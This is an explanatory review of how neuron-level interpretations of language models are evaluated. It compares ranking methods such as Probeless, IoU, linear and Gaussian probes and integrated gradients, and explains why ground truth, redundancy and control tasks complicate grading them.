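# Evaluating methods for interpreting neurons in language models: how ground truth is built and where neuron-level interpretations fail

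## What a claim about a neuron says, and what would make it true

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each word is to continue a text or fill a gap in it. To get these probabilities from the text, it computes many intermediate numbers, and researchers call each one a neuron. Neuron interpretation is the attempt to say what particular neurons stand for or do. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) recounts early work, mostly from 2017 to 2020, that tied individual neurons to sentiment, syntax, bias or specific sequences of words. Other researchers have since looked for neurons that store facts, or used one language model to write a short description of every neuron in another. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) lists controlling a model's output, removing bias and shrinking models among the hoped-for uses.

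Claims about neurons are hard to check, partly because "this is a past-tense neuron" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may not be evidence for another.

### Two things called neurons

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a list of *d* numbers, for each token. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can come to reflect a "river" earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward network, also called the MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, give its formula as

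*h* = act(*h̃* *W*₁) *W*₂

Here *h̃* is the vector that comes out of attention, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are matrices of learned weights, and act is a simple nonlinear function that works on each number separately. The first matrix expands the *d* numbers into a longer list, typically of length 4*d*, and the second compresses that list back to *d*. (The formula leaves out the shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, and some rescaling.)

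Some papers use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of a layer's output vector. By this definition, BERT-base, a 2018 Google model that much of the neuron literature examines, has 768 neurons per layer, because its output vectors have *d* = 768 dimensions. Sajjad and colleagues broaden the definition to any single output dimension of any component, so an attention head in BERT-base has 64 neurons. Other papers use "neuron" to mean a hidden unit of the feed-forward network, which has 4*d* of them per layer, or 3,072 in BERT-base. Feldhus and Kopf use this definition, which gives GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model, 307,200 neurons in total.

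Hidden units and output coordinates differ in what zeroing them removes and in what counts as being "on". If *a*ⱼ is the value of hidden unit *j*, the formula becomes *h* = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*w*ⱼ, where *w*ⱼ is row *j* of *W*₂. Each hidden unit therefore adds a fixed vector to the output, scaled by its value. Setting that value to zero removes the vector and leaves the layer's other contributions unchanged. An output coordinate sums a little of what every hidden unit contributes, plus whatever arrives through the shortcuts from earlier layers, so zeroing it removes part of all of these at once. Feldhus and Kopf treat a hidden unit as having fired when its value is positive. Output coordinates have no such natural off value, and both signs may matter. A finding about one kind of neuron therefore needs to be tested again before it is applied to the other.

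For both kinds, a neuron's activation is its value on a given token. This value depends on context, so the same word can produce different activations in different sentences.

### Four claims about one neuron

Suppose a researcher runs some thousands of sentences through BERT-base and notices that coordinate 412 of layer 7 takes high values on "walked", "opened" and "decided". (The neuron is invented.) She calls it a past-tense neuron. She may mean any of the following:

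1. Correlation: its activation differs between past-tense verbs and other words.
2. Prediction: it is among the neurons from which one can best tell whether a word is in the past tense.
3. Description: the phrase "past-tense verbs" covers all the inputs that activate it, and only those.
4. Dependence: the model's output depends on it for tense.

The weakest claim is that a neuron's activation correlates with a concept. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, treat a concept as a set of tokens and compare it with all the other tokens in the corpus. Under that definition, a new sample of text would refute the claim if the neuron's average activation were the same on both sets of tokens. But the result depends on the comparison group. A neuron that activates strongly on every verb, whatever its tense, will easily pass as a past-tense neuron,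 because most other words are not verbs. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, examine only words that have the attribute in question. For tense, this means comparing past forms with other tensed forms, and the same neuron would fail that test.

The claim that neuron 412 predicts tense means that it is among the best predictors of tense. It may correlate strongly with tense and still not be among them, if a hundred other neurons correlate more strongly. A set of, say, ten other neurons would refute the claim if a classifier could predict tense better from them than from any ten that include 412. "Best" can mean best alone or most useful in a group, and a neuron that is excellent alone can add nothing to a group that already contains a near copy of it. Checking every group is infeasible because there are roughly 2 × 10²² ways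 to pick ten neurons out of 768. Antverg and Belinkov point out that finding the best subset is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Methods that rank neurons therefore approximate, each with its own scoring formula, so in practice "among the best predictors" means "among the best according to this method".

A description can fail by including inputs the neuron doesn't respond to or by leaving out inputs it does respond to. If neuron 412 stays low on "slept" and "went", it does not respond to all past-tense verbs, and if it is high on "red" and "hundred", it does not respond only to them. Both failures together would suggest that the neuron tracks the ending "-ed", which coincides with the past tense often enough in ordinary English text to keep the correlation claim true. The choice of text also matters. Sajjad and colleagues recount how an earlier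 study identified a "horse racing" neuron from the inputs with the highest activations. In 2018, Poerner and colleagues generated new sentences to drive the neuron higher and found that it responded to racing in general, which the original corpus had been too narrow to show.

Testing whether a model's output depends on a neuron is different because it requires changing the neuron and observing what the model then produces. Antverg and Belinkov count an intervention on tense as successful only if it changes the tense and keeps the same verb. Changing "makes" to "made" succeeds, but changing it to "make" (wrong tense) or "prepared" (different verb) does not. The claim that tense depends on a neuron would therefore lose support if moving the neuron through its usual range left the output's tense unchanged, or if the tense changed only when much else changed too.

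In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Bau and colleagues altered the single neuron most predictive of tense in a translation model of a type that predates the transformer's dominance. Using the replacement value that worked best, they turned past into present in 67% of cases and present into past in 49%, so the output did depend on that neuron for tense. But the control was rather imprecise. Of 3,235 present-tense cases, 1,363 ended up aligned with a translated word in neither tense, and the counts don't show whether the model produced another verb form, a noun or a mistake.

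### Encoded information and used information

The claims about correlation, prediction and description concern encoded information, which someone with access to the activations can read from them. Only the dependence claim concerns used information, the part that affects the model's output. Antverg and Belinkov applied this distinction to individual neurons and argued that researchers who relied on classifiers to study them had largely neglected it.

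A model can carry information it does not use, because nothing in training prevents it. Suppose the word "yesterday" appears in a sentence. Some early layer registers it, and that information affects both neuron 412 and, by a separate route, the verb that the model predicts. Neuron 412's activation then rises whenever the past tense is coming, but the neuron has no part in producing it. A probe (a classifier trained to predict a concept from activations) would still read tense from the neuron well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how accurately a probe recovers a property and how much that property matters to the model's task.

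Joshi and colleagues sort evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which has three rungs, from lowest to highest: associations in observed data, the effects of deliberate changes, and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evidence from one rung does not establish claims on a higher one. They use the example of refusal, when a model declines harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, this shows that refusal can be decoded there, but not that the layer computes it. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, this shows that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that those activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold up against new ways of tricking the model.

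For neuron 412, sentences in which it is highly active on past-tense verbs support the first three claims but not the fourth, however many there are. The same is true of a written description that correctly predicts the neuron's activations on new text, which Joshi and colleagues class as associational evidence. A successful intervention does support dependence. It may show that changing the neuron's activation is enough to change the tense, but not that the model needs the neuron, since another route might have the same effect, let alone that no other neuron has the same role.

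Joshi and colleagues' position on the top rung is open to some dispute. They hold that necessity is a claim about individual cases, and that such claims are mostly unverifiable without controlled supervision. But a network, unlike a patient in a drug trial, can be run twice on the same sentence, once with the neuron intact and once with it altered. This still leaves open which value to give the altered neuron and what to hold fixed in the rest of the network, and Joshi and colleagues do ask for both to be specified.

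In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their methods supported. The figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which they count as potentially causal but which some researchers may use merely by convention. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. Either way, the verb in a paper's abstract is a poor guide to which of the four claims its experiments support.

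### Why nobody has an answer key

Grading a method by comparing the neurons it selects with the correct ones requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which neurons carry a function or of what a given neuron computes. Sajjad and colleagues noted in 2021 that no such annotation existed, and Fan and colleagues concluded in 2023 that creating it by hand was impractical. Labour is the lesser problem, but it is still substantial. At five minutes per neuron, a single pass over GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards, would take some 25,600 hours, or around thirteen years of full-time work.

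The larger problem is that the question "which neurons are the past-tense neurons?" may have no single right answer. One reason is redundancy, where several neurons carry the same information and one can stand in for another. Sajjad and colleagues report that Dalvi and colleagues (2020) grouped neurons whose activations rise and fall together, and classed 85% of the neurons in the pretrained models they studied as redundant. Suppose ten separate signals determine a verb's tense, and the network holds each signal in two interchangeable neurons. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally good sets of ten neurons. For any set, there is another that shares no neurons with it, so two methods could both be right without picking any of the same neurons.

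Concepts also spread over many neurons, each carrying only a part, in what researchers call a distributed representation. In the studies that Sajjad and colleagues survey, small closed categories such as articles or the months of the year were represented by few neurons, while nouns were represented by many. Hennigen and colleagues found in 2020 that BERT needed up to 35 neurons to capture a grammatical property for which fastText, an older system with one fixed vector per word, needed two. If a property such as tense is spread over 35 neurons, a yes-or-no label for one of them captures little about how the model represents it.

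A neuron can also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. Neuron 412, for example, might respond most strongly to past-tense verbs and moderately to the names of chemicals. An annotator who looked only at the top examples would miss the chemicals. The survey *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) concluded that interpretations of such neurons are more likely to be wrong or incomplete, and called the neurons' origin an open question. Feldhus and Kopf have since attributed polysemantic neurons to superposition, in which a model represents a vast number of concepts as overlapping combinations of neurons. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe polysemanticity as widespread in large language models and say that methods that write a description in a single pass struggle to capture it.

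An annotator who sees only a neuron's activations can judge at most the description claim, even with unlimited text. *Toward Transparent AI* uses the term "frivolous neurons" for neurons that are unimportant to the network. Such a neuron could have a perfectly accurate label and still have no effect on what the model writes.

Researchers therefore grade their methods against substitutes for an answer key:

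- the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the selected neurons, which bears on prediction;
- agreement between different methods, on the assumption that neurons which many methods select are more likely to be right;
- models in which the researchers know the relevant neurons because they planted them or built the network themselves;
- the change in the model's output when someone alters the selected neurons, which bears on dependence;
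- how well a written description predicts a neuron's activations on new text;
- how well a written description predicts what altering the neuron does to the output;
- human judgement of whether a description is correct or plausible.

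## How methods rank neurons for a concept

To find the neurons for a concept, most methods give every neuron a score and sort the neurons by it. A researcher who wants the past-tense neurons then takes the first ten or fifty from this neuron ranking. The scores rest on different assumptions about how neurons carry a concept, and a small example is enough to make them disagree. Here are the activations of two invented neurons on three past-tense and three present-tense verbs:

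| Neuron | walked | opened | decided | walks | opens | decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Neuron B separates the tenses perfectly. Neuron A has one very large value, on "walked", but otherwise separates them poorly, because its values are lower on "opened" and "decided" than on "walks" and "opens".

The formulas below mostly follow the notation of Fan and colleagues. *z*(*n*, *w*) is the activation of neuron *n* on token *w*, *C* is the set of tokens that have the concept, *Ĉ* is the set of tokens that don't, and *R*(*n*, *C*) is the neuron's score.

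### Probeless: the difference between two averages

Antverg and Belinkov proposed a method that trains no probe and therefore called it Probeless. In the version that Fan and colleagues use, the score is

*R*(*n*, *C*) = μ(*C*) − μ(*Ĉ*)

where μ is the neuron's average activation over a set of tokens. Neuron A averages 3.10 on the past-tense verbs and 0.23 on the others, so it scores 2.87. Neuron B scores 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. Probeless therefore ranks A first, on the strength of a single word.

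The method assumes that all neurons have activations on a comparable scale. If every activation of B were ten times larger, B would score 8.0 and rank above A, although it would carry the same information. Later layers can multiply a neuron's value by large or small weights, so its scale alone is weak evidence of its importance. In an appendix, Fan and colleagues try a variant, MeanSelect, that divides the difference by the range of the neuron's activations on the concept's tokens. This reverses the order in the example, with 4.0 for B and 0.32 for A. But a neuron that barely varies on those tokens can get a huge score from a tiny difference.

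Probeless also uses only average activations. A neuron that takes the value 2 on half of all past-tense verbs, −2 on the other half and 0 on everything else would score zero, even though its activations identify past-tense verbs perfectly.

The original formula differs slightly. Antverg and Belinkov compute a separate average *q*ᵥ(*n*) for each value *v* of an attribute, and add up the absolute differences between all pairs of values:

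*r*(*n*) = Σ |*q*ᵥ(*n*) − *q*ᵥ′(*n*)|

This formula can rank top a neuron that is consistently low on past-tense verbs, while the signed version ranks it last. For attributes with three values, such as first, second and third person, the sum over pairs depends only on the gap between the highest and lowest averages. A neuron whose average differs only for the third person can therefore tie with one whose three averages are evenly spaced.

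### IoU: the overlap between a neuron and a concept

Intersection over union (IoU) takes no account of an activation's size beyond whether it exceeds a threshold δ. The method collects the tokens on which the neuron exceeds δ and compares them with the tokens that have the concept. The score is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

*R*(*n*, *C*) = |{*w* : *z*(*n*, *w*) > δ} ∩ *C*| / |{*w* : *z*(*n*, *w*) > δ} ∪ *C*|

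An IoU of 1 means that the neuron is on for all of the concept's tokens and no others. Suppose each neuron counts as on for its three highest activations. For B these are the three past-tense verbs, so its IoU is 3/3 = 1.0. For A they are "walked", "opens" and "walks". Only "walked" is in the past tense, and these three words and the past-tense verbs make five distinct words in total, so A's IoU is 1/5 = 0.2. IoU ranks B above A, the opposite of Probeless's ranking.

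This result depends on the threshold. With δ = 1.5 for both neurons, A is on for "walked" and scores 1/3, while B is never on and scores 0, so A ranks first. With δ = 0, both are on for five of the six verbs and tie at 0.6.

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) used the score in reverse, to find the concept that best fitted a given neuron. For an image model, they set the threshold so that a neuron counted as on for the top 0.5% of its activations. For a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, they examined hidden units whose values cannot go below zero, and counted any positive value as on.

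A percentile threshold caps the IoU. If a neuron is on for 0.5% of tokens and the concept covers 5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1. A neuron that responds to every past-tense verb can then get the same IoU as one that responds to only a tenth of them. A fixed threshold can give a high IoU to a neuron that is always on, because that neuron's IoU equals the share of tokens that have the concept. If half the tokens have the concept, the IoU is 0.5.

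La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, found in image models that changing the activation threshold changed neurons' explanations, and even which categories of concept appeared in them. Their preliminary experiments also indicated that the network used several ranges of activation to make decisions, so the highest values gave only a partial view. They therefore divided each neuron's activations into clusters and explained each cluster separately.

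### Linear probes: lasso, ridge and elastic net

A linear probe considers all neurons together. It multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the token has the concept. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise

*L*(θ) = −Σ log *P*θ(*c* | *z*(*w*)) + λ₁ Σ |θₙ| + λ₂ Σ θₙ²

The first sum runs over tokens and measures how badly the probe fits the labels. Here *z*(*w*) is the list of all activations on token *w*, and *c* is the token's correct label. The other two sums run over neurons and penalise large weights, with λ₁ and λ₂ controlling how strongly. After training, a neuron's score is the absolute value of its weight, *R*(*n*, *C*) = |θₙ|.

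Lasso uses only the λ₁ penalty, ridge uses only the λ₂ penalty, and elastic net uses both. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) introduced the elastic-net version for neurons under the name linguistic correlation analysis (LCA).

Lasso penalises each additional unit of weight equally, so a neuron's weight becomes exactly zero if the neuron improves the fit by less than the penalty. Ridge's penalty grows with the square of the weight, so small weights add almost no penalty and training leaves many of them. Lasso therefore suits concepts encoded by a few specialised neurons, and ridge those spread across many. Dalvi and colleagues expected to find both kinds of concept, so they chose elastic net as a compromise.

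Researchers must also choose how strong to make the penalties, and the probe's accuracy may not be enough to guide that choice. When Dalvi and colleagues trained probes to recognise English parts of speech, accuracy was 94.0% with no penalty and 93.4% with λ₁ = λ₂ = 10⁻⁵, the setting they adopted. Many smaller values gave similar accuracy, but the penalties directly control the ranking. Fan and colleagues later set both penalties to 0.01, a setting at which the earlier probe's accuracy had fallen to 46%. The two studies are only loosely comparable, because Fan and colleagues used other models and trained each probe to distinguish only two classes.

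As a very strong lasso penalty is weakened, the first neuron to get any weight is the one that Probeless ranks first. When all weights are zero, the improvement in fit from giving a neuron a little weight is proportional to μ(*C*) − μ(*Ĉ*), provided that the probe also has an unpenalised constant term. The first neuron is therefore the one with the largest difference in averages, whatever its sign, which is A in the example. With a weak penalty, the weight goes to B, which separates the tenses by itself. This may help explain why Fan and colleagues found that lasso and Probeless often select the same neurons.

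Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) warned in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* that rankings based on weights are sensitive to correlations between neurons, to each neuron's variance and to the penalties. For example, if B's activations were half as large, an unpenalised probe would need to double B's weight to make the same predictions, and B would move up the ranking. A penalised probe might rely on another neuron instead, because doubling B's weight would increase the penalty.

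A linear probe can even give a large weight to a neuron that doesn't correlate with the concept. Suppose neuron D's activation is a tense signal plus a much larger sentence-length signal, and neuron E carries only the length signal. Subtracting E from D recovers the tense, so the probe may give both neurons large weights. E helps predict tense only in combination with D. Its average activation is the same for past and present, so Probeless would give it a score of zero.

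When an attribute has more than two values, each neuron has several weights, and researchers must combine them. Dalvi and colleagues take the neurons that make up a small percentage of the total weight for each value, then gradually raise the percentage and add the new neurons to the list. Antverg and Belinkov observed that this gives each value an equal share of the list. If one value has ten important neurons and another has two, each gets five of the first ten places, so three unimportant neurons rank above five important ones. Antverg and Belinkov instead sorted neurons by their average absolute weight, which worked better in their early experiments.

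### What happens when one neuron copies another

Now add a neuron C that is an exact copy of B. The probe's predictions depend only on the sum of the two weights, because θ_B *z* + θ_C *z* = (θ_B + θ_C) *z*. Suppose this sum is 2. The fit to the labels is then the same however the probe splits it, and only the penalties can differ:

| Weight on B | Weight on C | Lasso: sum of absolute weights | Ridge: sum of squared weights |
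|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If the two neurons' weights add up to a positive total *s*, the lasso penalty is λ₁*s* for every split in which neither weight is negative. The sum of the squared weights is *s*²/2 + 2(θ_B − *s*/2)², which is smallest when each weight is *s*/2. Ridge therefore splits the weight equally. Elastic net does too, because its lasso penalty is the same for all splits without a negative weight and its ridge penalty is smallest for the equal one.

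Under lasso, the ranking depends on how the probe is trained. Gradient descent, the usual method, changes the weights of B and C by the same amount as long as both stay positive, so any difference between their random starting values remains. One run might rank B first and C far below it, and another might do the reverse. Both rankings would be equally good, and neither would be evidence that B and C encode different things.

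Neurons in real models are rarely exact copies of each other, but they can be close. Lasso tends to select only one neuron from a correlated group, which Dalvi and colleagues give as a reason for adding the ridge penalty. Among near-copies, lasso may select whichever neuron is slightly more useful in the training sample, and another sample could change the choice. A neuron's absence from a lasso ranking is therefore poor evidence that it doesn't encode the concept.

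Ridge splits weight equally among identical neurons. With ten copies, each gets about a tenth of the weight, and a less informative neuron with no copies may rank above them all. If the copies do reach the top, they fill the list with ten versions of the same information. Probeless and IoU also give copies identical scores, so they can fill a list in the same way. B and C have no meaningful order for any of these methods to recover.

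### The Gaussian probe and greedy selection

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, whose method produced the figure of 35 BERT neurons for a grammatical property, chose neurons by how well a probe performs with them and ignored the size of its weights. Training a new probe for every candidate was an obstacle, because choosing 50 of 768 neurons one at a time takes more than 37,000 probes (768 for the first choice, 767 for the second, and so on).

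They avoided this by assuming that, for each value *v* of an attribute, the activations follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. It has a list of averages μᵥ and a table Σᵥ of how the neurons vary and vary together. For a word whose activations are *h*, the probability of value *v* is then

*p*(*v* | *h*) = *p*(*v*) *N*(*h* | μᵥ, Σᵥ) / Σᵤ *p*(*u*) *N*(*h* | μᵤ, Σᵤ)

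where *N* is the Gaussian density, *p*(*v*) is how common the value is, and the sum in the denominator runs over all values *u*. To get a probe for a few neurons, one simply deletes the other neurons' entries from μᵥ and Σᵥ. The method therefore needs only one round of training:

1. Fit the averages and the table for each value, using all neurons. (A mild prior assumption keeps the fit usable when there are more neurons than examples.)
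2. Score each neuron alone by the probability that its probe gives to the correct labels of new words, and select the best.
3. Try each remaining neuron together with those already selected, keep the one that gives the best result, and repeat.

The method ranks neurons in the order it selects them. In the constructed example, B and its copy C would tie for first place, since two narrow bell curves fit their values well and barely overlap. The program's tie-breaking rule would decide which came first. The other would then add almost nothing and could land far down the list.

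This probe fits a separate average and spread for each value, so it can use the neuron that jumps between 2 and −2 on past-tense verbs, which Probeless would miss. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that two neurons in a multilingual version of BERT were enough to separate most past-tense from present-tense English verbs.

The selection procedure is greedy, in that it takes the best next step and never revisits a choice, so it can miss neurons that work well only together. For example, neurons D and E may together predict tense perfectly, although D is weak alone and E is useless alone. If another neuron is a fairly good predictor by itself, the procedure selects it first and then tests only pairs that include that neuron, so it never tests D with E. Antverg and Belinkov note that the procedure tries every possibility only for a set of one, and that the share of sets it leaves untested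 grows with set size.

The Gaussian assumption makes the procedure pass over neurons whose activations have a different shape, however informative they are. The probe models these neurons badly, so adding one improves performance little. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues themselves found an example in fastText, where two dimensions were informative about whether a Portuguese word was singular or plural. The Gaussian probe had not favoured these dimensions, and the researchers found the pair only by fitting a different distribution.

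They also saw the probe's estimate of the available information fall after a certain number of neurons had been added. Adding neurons cannot reduce the real information, so the decline must come from the probe. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) found the same deterioration and attributed it to neurons that do not fit the Gaussian assumption well. The problem could be worse for hidden units than for the output coordinates these studies examined, because many hidden units are at or near zero most of the time.

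### Gradient scores and recent practice

All the scores so far use only activations and concept labels. If a neuron's outgoing weights were all zero, it could not affect anything later in the model, but its scores would stay the same. Attribution methods also use the rest of the network. They start from an output, such as the probability of a particular answer, and use gradients (the rate at which the output changes as a neuron's value changes) to estimate how much each neuron contributes to it.

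Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, used a common version called integrated gradients. If *a* is the neuron's activation on the input, *a*₀ its value on a baseline input and *f* the output, the score is

Attr(*n*) = (*a* − *a*₀) ∫₀¹ *f*′(*a*₀ + α(*a* − *a*₀)) dα

where *f*′ is the gradient with respect to the neuron. In practice, they moved the neuron from its baseline value to its actual value in 20 steps and averaged the gradients along the way. The hidden unit with no outgoing weights would score zero. But so would any neuron whose activation happened to equal its baseline value, even if the output were highly sensitive to it, so the choice of baseline matters.

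Li and colleagues tested six models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, on questions with one true and one false answer, and kept the questions each model got right. For each neuron, they subtracted its score for the false answer from its score for the true one. They kept neurons that stood out on at least 40% of the questions, and used a separate half of the data to test whether the average difference was above zero. This produced between 35 and 655 "truth neurons" per model. The number depends partly on the cut-off for standing out, which they tuned by hand for each model.

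Activation scores also remain in use. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) matches neurons in image models to concepts by IoU. For language models, *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looks for hidden units in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 that respond to feminine, masculine or gender-neutral sentences. It compares its method with two earlier ones, the first of which selects the neurons with the highest activations for each category. The second, LAPE, uses only how often a neuron is active in each category and selects neurons whose activity is concentrated in few of them.

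You and colleagues combine three measures: the difference in averages divided by the typical spread (Cohen's *d*), the same difference divided by the average on the other categories, and a comparison of how often the neuron is positive. Neuron B scores higher than neuron A on Cohen's *d* (8.0 against 0.79), but A scores higher on the relative difference (12.3 against 8.0). They tie on the frequency measure, because both are positive on all three past-tense verbs and on two of the three others. Which neuron ranks higher in the combined score would therefore depend on how the measures are scaled. You and colleagues normalise each measure across all neurons.

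## Grading a ranking without ground truth: classifier accuracy and agreement between methods

In the six-verb example, Probeless put neuron A first and IoU put neuron B first. When methods disagree like this about real neurons, researchers have usually trained a new probe on each method's selection and preferred the method whose neurons gave the more accurate probe. In 2023, Fan and colleagues proposed instead scoring each method by how much its selection overlaps with those of other methods. Both tests need only activations and labelled words, so they are easy to run on almost any model, but this also limits what they can show.

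### Training a probe on the top *k* neurons

To grade a ranking for tense, a researcher takes its first *k* neurons, say ten, and discards the other 758. She trains a probe to tell past from present using only those ten activations and measures its accuracy on new words. Repeating this for larger *k* gives a curve of accuracy against *k*, which should rise sooner for a better ranking.

The result depends on the probe as well as the neurons. Antverg and Belinkov pointed out that earlier studies graded each ranking with the same probe that had produced it, so a ranking could look good merely because its probe was good. Suppose probe X produces ranking 1 and reaches 80% accuracy on its top ten neurons, while probe Y produces ranking 2 and reaches 85% on its top ten. If Y would reach 90% on ranking 1's neurons and X only 75% on ranking 2's, then ranking 1 is better with either probe, and ranking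 2 scored higher only because it was graded with Y.

To separate the two, Antverg and Belinkov paired each of seven rankings with both the linear probe and the Gaussian probe. Three rankings came from the linear probe's weights, the Gaussian probe's greedy selection and Probeless. Three more were the same rankings reversed, and the last was random. They ran all fourteen pairings on output coordinates of multilingual BERT, with *k* up to 150. The words came from nine languages, and the concepts were 13 grammatical attributes, such as tense, gender and case. Not every language had usable data for every attribute, so they tested 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer across layers 2, 7 and 12.

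One would expect each ranking to beat the random one, and the random one to beat every reversed ranking, whichever probe does the grading. This happened in slightly under half of the combinations. The rest followed one of two other patterns:

- The Gaussian probe, given random neurons or even a reversed ranking, beat the linear probe with its own best neurons once *k* was large enough.
- The linear probe, given random neurons or a reversed ranking, beat the Gaussian probe with its own best neurons. In some of these cases, the Gaussian probe's accuracy fell as it received more neurons, and it could end up below what one would get by always guessing the most common value.

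The split is approximate because it comes from a clustering algorithm that was set to find three groups. But the same patterns appeared in XLM-R, another multilingual model, and most combinations followed the same pattern in both models.

Under the older practice, a researcher could therefore prefer a deliberately bad ranking to a good one. Accuracy is more informative when rankings are compared using the same probe. In these comparisons, each probe was significantly more accurate with any of the three rankings than with random neurons, and significantly more accurate with random neurons than with a reversed ranking, so all three methods tend to place informative neurons above uninformative ones.

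Choosing between the three is harder because the best one depends on *k*. For small sets, even the linear probe did better with the Gaussian method's neurons than with its own, but for larger sets it did better with its own. Probeless usually did worse than both. If Antverg and Belinkov had used only matched pairs, they would have found the Gaussian method significantly better at 10 and 50 neurons and significantly worse at 150, but they would not have known how much of this was due to the probe.

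Probeless may have done poorly partly because its top ten neurons can be near-copies of each other, and a probe trained on ten copies predicts little better than a probe trained on one. The low grade is fair if the goal is to predict tense from as few neurons as possible. But if the goal is to find every neuron that encodes tense, a list that correctly includes all ten copies would unfairly score lower than one with a single copy and nine weaker neurons.

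### Control tasks and probe selectivity

A probe can also be accurate because it has learned the label for each individual word. If "walked" is common in the training data, the probe can learn to recognise that word from the activations and label it "past". It would then label "walked" correctly in the test data too, even if nothing in the activations represented tense itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how well a probe can memorise labels. For part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and gave it to every occurrence of that word. "Walked" might always be labelled a preposition, and "river" a pronoun. They drew common tags more often, so that the random labels had about the same mix of tags as the real ones. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so the probe has to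 memorise the label for each word and can only guess for words that were not in the training data. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on whole layers of ELMo, a 2018 language model that is not a transformer. The results for the first layer include:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
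|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large network learned the random ones nearly as well. Its accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the large network was slightly better at the random version (93.0%) than the real one (92.3%). Shrinking the hidden layer reliably helped, but dropout, a popular technique that switches off random parts of a probe during training, did not.

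The choice between accuracy and selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer might just make words easier to identify. The same could happen with neuron rankings, since a set of neurons that identifies individual words well could give higher accuracy than one that encodes tense.

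In Antverg and Belinkov's control tasks, the linear probe was more selective than the Gaussian probe beyond a certain number of neurons, whatever the ranking. They concluded that the Gaussian probe memorises, which would explain much of the pattern in which it beat the linear probe even with bad neurons. Most of the part-of-speech combinations followed that pattern, and a large share of their words are function words such as pronouns and determiners. There are few distinct function words and they occur often, so a probe gains a lot of accuracy by memorising them.

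Selectivity is also flawed, because accuracy on the control task depends on the activations as well as the probe. The measure assumes that random labels cannot be in the activations, so any success with them must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran the same control task on a language model with random weights, and accuracy dropped substantially for all three probing methods. A set of neurons that identifies words well will therefore raise accuracy on the control task and lower the probe's selectivity, even if the same neurons encode tense perfectly. This matters less for Antverg and Belinkov's comparison, because they gave both probes the same neurons, but it would be a serious problem for anyone who used selectivity to compare two rankings.

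*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task gives each word a single label, even though a word like "walk" can be a noun or a verb in real text. Combined with the random assignment of labels, this can make the task fairly trivial and nothing like natural language.

High selectivity can also mislead. A probe that only detects the ending "-ed" would be highly selective without detecting tense. It would do well on the past tense and badly on random labels, because words that end in "-ed" don't share a label in the control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. High selectivity does rule out memorisation of single words as an explanation for high accuracy, and researchers still use it for that. *Designing and Contextualising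 Probes for African Languages* (2025), for example, gave every word in its data a random part of speech to put its probes' accuracy in context.

### How well random neurons do

Fan and colleagues graded four methods with a linear probe that had no penalty on its weights, and included random neurons for comparison. Each concept was one part-of-speech tag, such as past-tense verbs, and the probe had to tell its words from an equal number of other words, so guessing would give 0.50. These are average accuracies over all tags and all layers of BERT:

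| Number of neurons | Ridge | Lasso | Probeless | IoU | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
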